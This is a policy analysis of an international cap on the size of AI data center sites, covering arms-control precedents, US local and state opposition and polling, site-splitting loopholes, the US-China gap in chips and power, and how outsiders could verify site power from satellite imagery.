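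Capacity rented abroad would raise the same problem as the British and French submarines. Brezhnev wanted 200 extra launchers because his opponent's allies had missiles outside the limit, and a government might likewise object that its rival's companies could rent a very large campus in a country that hadn't signed. Washington couldn't count on a missile under French command, but a company can run its own software on chips it rents in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi. A cap would therefore have to cover the countries that host large sites as well as those whose companies use them.

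The short life of chips makes a cap easier to phase in. The Washington treaty generally let navies replace a battleship only after 20 years, so the exemption for *Hood* would last a generation. Most chips at an exempt AI site will probably need replacing within three to seven years, and a treaty could require the replacements to fit under the cap. New START gave both sides seven years to meet its limits, and much of what the United States removed was equipment it no longer needed. However, a cap in watts would still let owners modernise, as all these arms treaties did.

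Inspectors would have relatively few places to visit. New START's quota of 18 inspections a year would allow two visits to each of the eight sites forecast to exceed 1 GW by the end of 2028. It would be harder to check that neighbouring campuses their owner had declared as separate sites weren't really a single site.

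## Do larger sites turn domestic politics against a cap or toward one?

A large AI site draws opposition while its owner is planning it, but more people come to depend on it once builders and lenders have put money in. By early December 2026, American voters had decided 49 local measures on data centers and had chosen to limit development in 46 of them. These votes show only limited support for a facility cap, because most of the new rules respond to worries about electricity bills, water and noise, which an owner can often address without building a smaller site.

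### Who needs the site finished?

Larger sites may harden resistance to a cap, partly because more money has already been spent on them. In the earlier example of a 2 GW campus cut to 1 GW, the loss grew from about $0.7 billion before construction to $22 billion on opening day, with lenders and a guarantor bearing most of it. The utility Entergy plans ten gas plants largely for Meta's Hyperion campus. A 5 GW campus might employ 12,000 to 23,000 builders at a time, and their unions would want the next phase to go ahead. These groups are small compared with the electorate, but each would lose a lot under a cap, so they would lobby hard against it.

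Local governments want the revenue. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat who favours tougher rules, said state and federal cuts had left them "desperate for revenue" (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*).

A single project can block a limit. Reuters' *Factbox-Authorities restricting data centres amid AI boom* reports that Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium on new data centers above 20 MW, with votes from both parties. Governor Janet Mills supported a moratorium in principle but vetoed the bill because it made no exception for one project in the town of Jay. An international cap could easily meet the same objection over a much larger campus.

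The few local votes that favoured the industry also fit this argument. Harwood, North Dakota, voted 325 to 105 against stricter reviews of large developments. The town had already rezoned 320 acres for a multibillion-dollar data center, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion of bonds for a data center already under construction, according to *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026). However, Harwood's mayor disputes that the town's vote was a referendum on data centers, and Clarksville voted on financing, not on whether to build.

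The national sums are also large. Lacalle (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing’s Biggest Gift*, puts AI capital spending at $690 billion to $725 billion in 2026. That equals a little over 2 percent of American output, but it contributes less than that to US growth because companies spend part of it abroad or on imported chips. Some host countries depend on the sector far more. In Malaysia, data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of the investment approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). But the largest known site there has 473 MW, so a 1 GW cap wouldn't affect it, and Malaysia might gain if owners had to spread their capacity over more places.

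### Money and the president

The industry and its owners spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company owns the record site, spent $474 million backing Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates. Musk has many other political interests, so only part of that sum can count as lobbying for AI sites. Prominent AI firms spent millions of dollars on both sides of races in Ohio, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

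Data Center Resistance, a campaign group with an interest in stressing the imbalance, estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent opponents by about 100 to 1 in the local ballot campaigns. If the estimate is even roughly right, the companies and their allies got very little for their money.

The industry's most powerful ally is Donald Trump. *Trump keeps embracing data centers even as they become toxic* (Bedayn, Levy and Bauer, 2026) reports that in August he said a mayor or governor should "absolutely want" a data center because the jobs and taxes were enormous. His party then lost both chambers of Congress. Lidovky.cz's *Budu spolupracovat se státy, které chtějí zbohatnout díky AI, napsal Trump* reports that he responded by saying he was 100 percent behind "super intelligence", his name for AI.

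Trump can veto laws until January 2029, by which time the record site would have 2.8 GW in the slow case. A treaty would also need the votes of two thirds of the Senate. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), so the treaty would need 11 Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it.

Some owners might come to favor a limit, though. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* cites market commentary suggesting that operating and fully approved capacity is becoming more valuable as local rules hold back competitors. The owner of an exempt 2 GW campus would benefit from a rule that stopped rivals from building one as large. Owners will therefore probably resist a cap much less if it spares existing sites than if it shrinks them.

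### What did voters reject?

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 40 results against the industry. Twenty of those measures banned or paused data centers: five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Another nine were non-binding, and the remaining eleven mostly concerned zoning, particular sites or requirements for voter approval.

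Many of these places are small. Upper Sandusky, Ohio, voted to ban data centers above 25 MW after campaigners collected 229 valid signatures, as one campaigner recounts in Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. A proposal to put the same limit in Ohio's constitution needed 413,487 signatures and failed to qualify for the ballot (Montminy, 2026, *Data Centers on the Ballot*). No state held a statewide vote on data centers.

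The opposition did reach statewide politics through the candidates. FOX 32 Chicago's *Data centers become a political flashpoint after midterms* reports that of the 34 winners in governor's races the Associated Press (AP) had called, 32 supported stronger rules on data centers and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. A Newsweek analysis, cited by Edwards (2026) in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, found that the lawmakers who most favored faster construction were the most likely to lose their seats. But Republicans were losing in much of the country, and analysts also blamed the conflict with Iran and higher fuel prices.

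Polls suggest the opposition is broad. The AP results in the table come from WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*. The Ohio result comes from FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), the Pew result from Savage Minds' *Technology Injunctions*, the NBC result from Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, and the ABC News figures from American Journal News. The table follows the wording in these reports, which may differ from the wording in the full questionnaires.

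| Poll | Position | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AP Voter Poll, November | Opposed the construction of a new data center in their community | about 75% |
| ABC News | Oppose building data centers in their communities | 72% |
| ABC News | Oppose building more data centers in the United States | 66% |
| AP-NORC, summer | Support limiting the number of new data centers that can be built | about 60% |
| Ohio Northern University, October | Support "legal restrictions and megawatt caps on hyperscale development" | 57% |
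| NBC exit poll, November | AI and data centers were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress | 56% |
| Pew, September | Data centers are "mostly bad for the environment" | 54% |

The two ABC News results differ by only six points, which suggests that most opponents object to more than a building in their own town. The Pew figure had risen from 39 percent in January, so opinion is changing quickly.

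None of these questions is about an international limit or the very largest sites. The Ohio question comes closest, but it groups megawatt caps with any other legal restriction. The AP-NORC question is about the number of data centers, which a cap on size would tend to increase. The eight sites due to exceed 1 GW by the end of 2028 would total 12.6 GW. Under a 1 GW cap, owners would need at least 13 sites for the same capacity, so more towns would have to accept one.

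### From towns to whole states

A state government can stop much larger projects than a town can. The Texas measures in the next table come from Lacalle, who opposes them, and the rest come from Reuters.

| Place | Measure in 2026 | Sites affected |
|---|---|---|
| New York | One-year construction moratorium, with no new discretionary environmental permits | 50 MW and above |
| Texas | Pause on grid approvals from August, and on environmental permits from September | 75 MW and above for grid approvals |
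| Pennsylvania | Governor's order requiring environmental safeguards, transparency and local approval | New AI data centers |
| Maine | 18-month moratorium, vetoed | Above 20 MW |
| Monterey Park, California | Permanent ban, approved by voters in June | All data centers |

Pennsylvania's order removes data centers from the state's fast-track permit programme and forbids agencies under the governor from signing secrecy agreements with developers, but it doesn't stop construction. New York officials are using the moratorium to write environmental standards, so large projects may resume under new conditions.

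These thresholds are far below any cap governments might set near the size of today's largest sites. Colossus 2 needs roughly 1,740 MW of facility power, about 35 times New York's threshold and 70 times the 25 MW in many local rules. A state that applied such rules to every new project would not need a 1 GW cap on new sites, but it would also stop hundreds of ordinary data centers that pose no comparable risk.

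The pauses will probably have little effect on the record for largest site before mid-2028, because the campuses expected to set it are already under construction and state law often protects projects that have their approvals. The effect should be larger on sites that would open in 2029 and 2030. Texas matters most, because so many developers want to build there. Lacalle says the Texas pause put almost 20 percent of all planned American capacity at risk of delay, but he doesn't explain how he got that figure. The state's incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, wants a formal moratorium.

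### Different complaints, different rules

Some people who oppose a local project don't object to large AI sites elsewhere. Kristin Wade, who works in technology, helped collect signatures against Project Sail, a planned $17 billion campus in Georgia that voters could block in January 2027. She told CBS News that data centers are necessary but belong in areas already zoned for industry (*Coweta County data center referendum petition moves to special election*). Wade would have little reason to support a cap if the developer moved the campus to an industrial site.

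Congress is considering rules that address similar complaints. Landsman plans one large bill that would make data centers pay for their own power and grid equipment, require them to disclose their water use, and ban secrecy agreements with officials. Another bill would require data centers to have their own power source. Its sponsors include Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who now also wants a moratorium, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). The biggest companies can meet these requirements most easily. SpaceXAI already has turbines for Colossus 2, while a small developer may struggle to get any. Rules meant to protect households could therefore favour a few very large sites over many smaller ones.

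Owners can also pay people to accept a site. Trump has suggested lower utility bills, money for teachers and direct payments to residents, and told communities to "Make the deal." A gigawatt of capacity costs its owner about $8.5 billion a year, and 1 percent of that would give each household in a county of 20,000 households $4,250 a year. Not everyone would take the money, but the owner of a gigawatt campus can afford to offer much more than the owner of a 50 MW site. If payments like these became normal, larger sites would weaken local support for a cap.

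Fear of AI itself could be a firmer basis for a cap. Landsman mentioned residents' worries about losing jobs to AI, and a data center industry lobbyist told WVXU that some opposition may be linked to concerns about AI (*Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers*, 2026). Serious accidents involving AI systems would probably add to that fear, but the polls here don't show how many voters are thinking of such accidents. The NBC question doesn't help much because it treats AI and data centers as one issue.

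The federal moratorium bill explicitly links limits on data centers to AI safety. Its official title, in the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), describes a halt until Congress passes legislation "that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence." w.media's *Bernie, AOC propose AI data center moratorium bill* (2026) reports that the bill would also restrict exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards, which would give a national law some force abroad without a treaty.

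The bill's chances have improved since the elections. *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (Times Republican, 2026) reports that leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium in November, and with Hawley's backing the idea has some support in both parties. Trump would still almost certainly veto the bill.

Lacalle argues that a moratorium would help China catch up, because in a technology race the rate at which a country adds computing capacity matters more than how much it already has. But according to Lacalle's own figures, the United States received 78 percent of the AI computing capacity added worldwide in the first half of 2026. A one-year pause would therefore give up a large part of the world's new capacity, but it would not erase the American lead. The objection is weaker against an international cap that China also had to obey, so some politicians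 who would never accept a national moratorium might accept a shared limit.

### Three towers in the Netherlands

Since 2022, the Dutch government has restricted very large data centers to two locations. Yet in January 2026 Microsoft won approval for a project divided into three towers, each below the size threshold. Reuters' short account doesn't include the authorities' justification, but the case suggests that developers could get around a facility cap by dividing a site into smaller buildings. Three neighbouring buildings with 900 MW of IT power each could all comply with a 1 GW limit, but together they would have 2.7 GW, more than twice the 1.25 GW at today's largest site.

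The American moratorium bill has a broader definition. It would cover "a facility or connected facilities" that develop or run AI models at scale, or that draw more than 20 MW at peak and use high-performance racks or liquid cooling (*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section*, 2026). That would apply to the three towers if they shared a power supply or a network. But if "connected" included long-distance fibre, Microsoft's campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, 1,100 km apart, would count as one facility. A workable cap would have to count neighbouring buildings under common control as one site, with a distance limit such as the 10 km that Epoch AI uses as a rule of thumb.

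Companies can also leave the area a limit covers. Singapore halted new data centers from 2019 to 2022, and companies began building across the border in Malaysia, as AFP (2026) reports. Amsterdam now bars new data centers and expansions until at least 2030. Blackridge Research's *How Data Center Moratoriums Are Reshaping Global Site Selection* puts the city's planned capacity at 250 MW, compared with 1.3 GW in London and 1.2 GW in Frankfurt. London and Frankfurt may have attracted some of Amsterdam's projects, but may also have grown for other reasons.

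In the United States, developers can try another town or state. The federal government is also offering them its land. SoftBank has considered a former federal site in Ohio, and other companies are developing projects on Army-controlled land in Texas and Utah, according to TechRadar's *'Public lands belong in public hands'*. American Journal News describes the policy as partly a way to get around state and local opposition. Democrats have introduced bills to stop the policy.

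Moving abroad may become harder. On 20 November, Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries, though he said he hadn't yet told his staff about the idea. A new export rule is more concrete. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that exporters may need a licence to supply an overseas data center that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. For an H100, that is

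1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

so the threshold equals about 760 H100e. The rule doesn't limit how large a site may be, but it does show that a government is willing to write a threshold for the computing capacity of data centers into law. It is a weaker barrier to American owners, since some companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt from the new licences for equipment sent to Malaysia and four other countries.

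A limit in one town or state can keep a site away from the people who live there without making the site smaller. Developers could also avoid an international cap by building elsewhere, unless it covered every country able to power and supply a gigawatt campus.

### Calls to slow AI itself

The summary of the American moratorium bill also quotes appeals from inside the AI field. One is a 2023 open letter whose signatories asked developers to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. If developers didn't pause, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Another is a later statement by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and other technology leaders, who want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it's safe and the public strongly supports it.

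Neither appeal calls for a limit on site size. A developer could observe a pause in training and still finish a 5 GW campus to serve customers, or break the pause on a campus well below a gigawatt. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who introduced the moratorium bill, are therefore using these appeals to support a halt in construction that the signatories didn't request. Musk signed the 2023 letter, and his company has since built the largest AI site in the world.

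## Do larger sites make agreement between governments harder or easier?

The eight sites due to exceed 1 GW by the end of 2028 are all in the United States. China has nothing comparable. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a campus in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest in the country. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that this campus has roughly 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. With the late-November figure for Colossus 2, the share is 5.5 percent. If both governments accepted a cap near the size of today's largest site, American companies would have to switch off equipment, while Chinese companies would only have to give up plans.

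### The lead in watts and the lead in computing

Huawei's Horinger campus is catching up in power but falling further behind in computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus's IT power will double by February 2028, when Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana should hold the record.

| | Late November 2026 | February 2028 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest American site, IT power | 1,246 MW | 1,632 MW |
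| Horinger, IT power | 170 MW | 351 MW |
| Horinger's share of power | 14% | 22% |
| Largest American site, computing capacity | 1,475,000 H100e | about 3,600,000 H100e |
| Horinger, computing capacity | 81,000 H100e | 141,000 H100e |
| Horinger's share of computing | 5.5% | 4% |

Huawei's chips provide less computing power per watt than the chips at Colossus 2. Horinger has about 0.48 million H100e per gigawatt, 40 percent of the ratio at Colossus 2. Horinger's next building would add about 0.27 million per gigawatt, while Hyperion should have about 2.2 million per gigawatt. Huawei's campus in Wuhu would be slightly larger than Horinger, but this hardly changes the comparison. It would have 151,000 H100e in December 2027, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

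China has plenty of electricity but too few good chips. The United States restricts exports of the best chips, and Huawei can't get enough high-bandwidth memory to make many itself. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same two years, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's total computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

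American policy could close the gap between American and Chinese sites much faster than Huawei could. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, warns in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in a year could let China build some of the world's largest AI sites. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so three million of them would have twice the computing capacity of Colossus 2. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Trump suggested in November that Nvidia might sell its newer Blackwell chips to China in two or three years.

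The gap between the two countries is also smaller than the gap between their largest sites. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100e (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), or an eighth of the world total, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's total is nearly twice the capacity of Colossus 2, but it is spread over many sites, so a cap on site size would affect almost none of it.

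### What would each side give up?

A 1 GW cap would require the United States to give up fairly little capacity today, but the amount by which its sites exceed the cap, added together, would be about 16 times as large by the end of 2028.

China would probably have nothing to switch off at either date. If Horinger kept growing at its forecast pace of about 1.6 times a year, it would reach 1 GW in the spring of 2030. Another Chinese site may reach that size sooner. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the AI developer DeepSeek is planning a gigawatt-scale site in Inner Mongolia, part of which would hold at least 160,000 Huawei chips. If those chips perform like the ones Epoch AI expects in Horinger's next building, they would equal about 78,000 H100e, a twentieth of what Colossus 2 has.

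A fixed cap becomes better for China and worse for the United States with each year that American sites grow. An American negotiator would want something in return, but China's agreement to limit sites it can't yet fill with chips would be worth little.

China would still have reason to dislike a cap in watts. A gigawatt site with Colossus 2's chips has 2.5 times the computing capacity of one with Horinger's. If Hyperion and Horinger develop as expected, the difference would be more than fivefold by 2028. A cap of 1 million H100e would set the same limit on computing capacity for both countries, and China could use its cheap and plentiful electricity to make up for weaker chips. A site at that limit would need 2.1 GW with Horinger's present chips, or about 845 MW with Colossus 2's.

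So China should prefer a cap on computing capacity, and the United States should prefer a cap on power. That is awkward because power is much easier to check from outside.

### Would the leader trade its advantage?

A government has little reason to give up a lead it expects to keep. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Trump doesn't want to share the American lead with China. It also cites Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. If each government thinks delay favours it, both will wait. The 1970 US-Soviet talks on multiple warheads failed partly because neither side would accept a ban that favoured the other.

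But a country with a lead can also offer the most in negotiations before that lead starts to shrink. The United States made that kind of offer in 1921, when it proposed to scrap unfinished battleships. By this reasoning, it should propose a cap on AI sites while its own are still far larger than China's.

Present forecasts give the United States a reason to wait. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. Huawei's main hope for much faster chips is a design that stacks circuits vertically, and Epoch AI doesn't expect the first such chips until 2030. An American government that believes these forecasts can make the same trade later from a stronger position. Congress was also reluctant to pay for the battleships, whereas private investors pay for AI sites and hope to profit from them.

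The United States might still give up a little of its lead to reduce a danger it shares with China. McGuire has argued for agreements that would limit China's AI development and put "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities", as quoted in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. A serious accident could make such agreements much more popular. Without one, the present American government seems unlikely to offer a cap that would mainly affect American companies.

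### What can outsiders check?

Horinger is a good test of verification from a distance, because outsiders can't rely on detailed filings like SpaceX's. Epoch AI's estimate has four steps:

1. Count and measure the cooling towers, as at other sites. For four buildings, they imply at most 286 MW of IT power.
2. Compare the result with other equipment. According to Xataka, Horinger's substation can supply 304 MW and its backup generators 230 MW.
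3. Look for signs that a building is running. A satellite records different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a turning fan leaves coloured smears in the image. Water vapour above the towers and parked cars are further clues.
4. Estimate the chips from Huawei's sales, allowing for the delay between sale and installation. This gives about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type.

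The estimate of maximum power is fairly solid, since estimates from the three kinds of equipment agree to within about a third. The contents of the buildings are much less certain. Epoch AI expects only 216 MW to be in use when all four buildings are running, based on a published figure of about 76 percent rack occupancy for the area. A satellite can't confirm how full the racks are, and an owner with spare chips could fill the empty ones within weeks.

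The dates are also uncertain. The estimate draws on seven high-resolution images, the latest from August 2026. Epoch AI expects the fourth building to start running in December only because a local government announced a completion filing in September and fitting out the servers should take about three more months.

Counting power equipment can also mislead. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* reports that SemiAnalysis counted 89 gas turbines at Colossus 2, with a total capacity of about 2.5 GW, over 40 percent more than the site's present load of roughly 1.74 GW. Some of the turbines are temporary, and SpaceXAI has promised to phase those out by July 2027. The same photographs show new halls where there was bare earth a few months ago, but not whether anyone has installed racks in them.

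The table separates what outsiders can learn from what inspectors would have to settle on the ground.

| Question | Evidence from outside | What needs access or records |
|---|---|---|
| Does a very large site exist? | Images of land clearing, halls and power lines | Little, unless the owner has disguised it |
| How much power could it use? | Cooling units, substations, generators | Equipment indoors or underground |
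| Is it running? | Turning fans, vapour, heat | How close it is to full load |
| How much power does it use? | Rough estimates from heat and fuel deliveries | Electricity meters |
| How much computing capacity does it have? | Chip sales combined with the power estimate | Type and number of chips |
| Is it training a new model? | Almost nothing | Records of the work, or devices on the chips |

Heat is better for confirming that a site is running than for measuring how much power it uses. Cooling towers carry away much of their heat in water vapour, so their surfaces may not look very hot, and the weather changes heat readings from day to day. An electricity meter is far more precise. If a site makes its own power, inspectors would also need meters on the generators and any batteries.

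Larger sites help with the first few questions, because ten 100 MW sites would be much harder to tell apart from ordinary data centers than one 1 GW site. But owners may respond to a cap by building more medium-sized sites, which would reduce this advantage.

### Enough access to reassure, but not enough to harm

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the inspection it requires. Each government has to see enough to be confident that the other is complying. But inspectors may also learn where the other side is weak, or how to attack it. A deal is possible only if

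access needed for assurance ≤ access each side can safely allow

Their cases are Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. They calculate that these arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. On this account, two governments may fail to agree on a limit they both want because no inspection is both thorough enough and safe enough.

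Governments have a good chance of being able to verify a cap in watts without revealing much sensitive information. Satellite images already show most large sites, so declaring their location gives away very little. Meters at the site boundary could provide most of the other information needed to check the cap. A detailed record of power use might reveal when a company starts and stops a training run, but a sealed meter that reported only the monthly peak would reveal much less.

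A cap in H100e is much harder, because both countries would have reasons to keep inspectors away from the chips. American companies wouldn't want foreign inspectors near the machines that hold their most valuable models. China might not want anyone to see how well Huawei's chips work or how many it has. An accurate count would also expose smuggled chips, which ChinaTalk believes make up a small but significant part of China's supply.

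A limit on training runs requires even closer inspection, because inspectors have to establish what the chips are doing. A larger campus has more models, customers and possibly military work in one place, so a careless inspection could do more damage.

New START let a host country cover its warheads while inspectors counted them, which helped protect its secrets. Owners of AI sites could similarly cover the racks and let inspectors count the power connections, but that would verify watts rather than chips. China should prefer a cap based on chips, even though inspections would then expose more of its secrets. A cap in watts would avoid much of that problem but preserve the American advantage in chips.

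### What are the two governments discussing?

No public account of the US-China talks mentions the size of AI sites. After Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 and 25 September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the next exchange was due by November. Before the summit, Trump said that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is".

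Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since said he wants to discuss AI agents that nobody can control, and how to keep cyber and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He added in a speech that the two countries expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported on 11 November in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

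By early December there was still no public report of the promised exchange, although the presidents had met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes warm words and promises of more cooperation on AI, but no major breakthrough. Besides the agreement on human involvement in military decisions, Bessent said that AI shouldn't act autonomously in major military operations, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same trip Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety. The two are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

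Experts from the two countries have suggested more ambitious rules, though not for data centers. In September, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals linked to a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times described them in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang wants a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. A hotline would also work only if both governments answered it, and Chinese officials refused American calls during the spy balloon incident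 of February 2023.

War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the official dialogue has no means of verification or enforcement and wouldn't restrain AI in either country. The article therefore treats the dialogue as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes misunderstandings less likely. The Brookings article that quotes McGuire agrees that the talks shouldn't aim for limits yet. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) goes further and urges the two governments to discuss the pace of AI development itself, which is closer to the purpose of a facility cap.

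Confidence-building measures could help prepare for a cap, even if that isn't their purpose. For example, governments that already report incidents to each other could also report every site above 1 GW. Epoch AI already publishes most of this information, so they would disclose little that is new, but they would have to agree on what counts as one site, which a cap would also require.

### Where American rules push the largest sites

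The United States tightened its export rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. A new licensing rule for foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies took effect on 19 November. HeadTopics reports that separate US licences for advanced chips cover Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and China has threatened countermeasures.

UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* describes a draft that would give existing data center operators 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain licences. Exporters and operators would also have to check who owns and controls their customers. Those checks would give the US government better records of who uses large sites abroad. The records could later help to verify a cap, but China would have no access to them.

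Trump's threat to tax American companies that build data centers abroad supports the same conclusion. He singled out Google's plan to invest $15 billion in Finland, and TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* notes that Meta and Anthropic have plans in Canada. Companies may well consider the threat when deciding where to put a multibillion-dollar campus.

Together, these policies would keep more of the largest sites in the United States. They also make it harder for Chinese companies to use a gigawatt campus in Southeast Asia before they can fill one at home. Fewer governments would then need to sign a cap, which is an advantage. But the cap would fall even more heavily on the United States, and the dispute over chips gives China another reason to suspect that American safety proposals are meant to hold it back. China already argues that AI safety shouldn't be a pretext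 for technological barriers, according to The Straits Times.

### Which changes in size would help?

If American sites keep growing and Chinese sites don't keep up, a cap near today's record will become harder to agree on. Violations would be easier to see, but detecting them isn't the main obstacle now. Outsiders can already estimate the power of the sites that a 1 GW cap would affect, but the two governments still aren't discussing such a cap.

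A Chinese gigawatt site would probably help agreement most, because both countries would then have something to give up and each could inspect the other's sites on similar terms. The DeepSeek project is the most obvious candidate. But if Chinese leaders expected to overtake the United States soon afterwards, they might prefer to wait, as Soviet leaders did in the 1960s while their missile force was catching up.

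A pause in growth would also make negotiation easier. During the ten months without a new record in 2027, negotiators could work from a nearly fixed list of the largest operating sites, though they would also have to deal with the campuses under construction.

A higher cap would avoid the immediate asymmetry. At 3 GW, neither country would have to switch anything off, and the largest American site wouldn't reach the limit until February 2029 in the slow case. China would gain little before then. Its main benefit would be a promise that the largest American sites wouldn't reach 5 or 10 GW, and it would have to trust the United States to keep that promise once the cap began to limit their growth.

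Growth in other countries would complicate a deal. The United Arab Emirates, for example, would want a say in any limit because of the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi. If developers instead shifted to many sites of about 350 MW, the size planned for Horinger, the United States and China would be more evenly matched in watts. But each would have many more places to inspect, and a cap on the size of the largest site would no longer limit much if fibre linked the sites.
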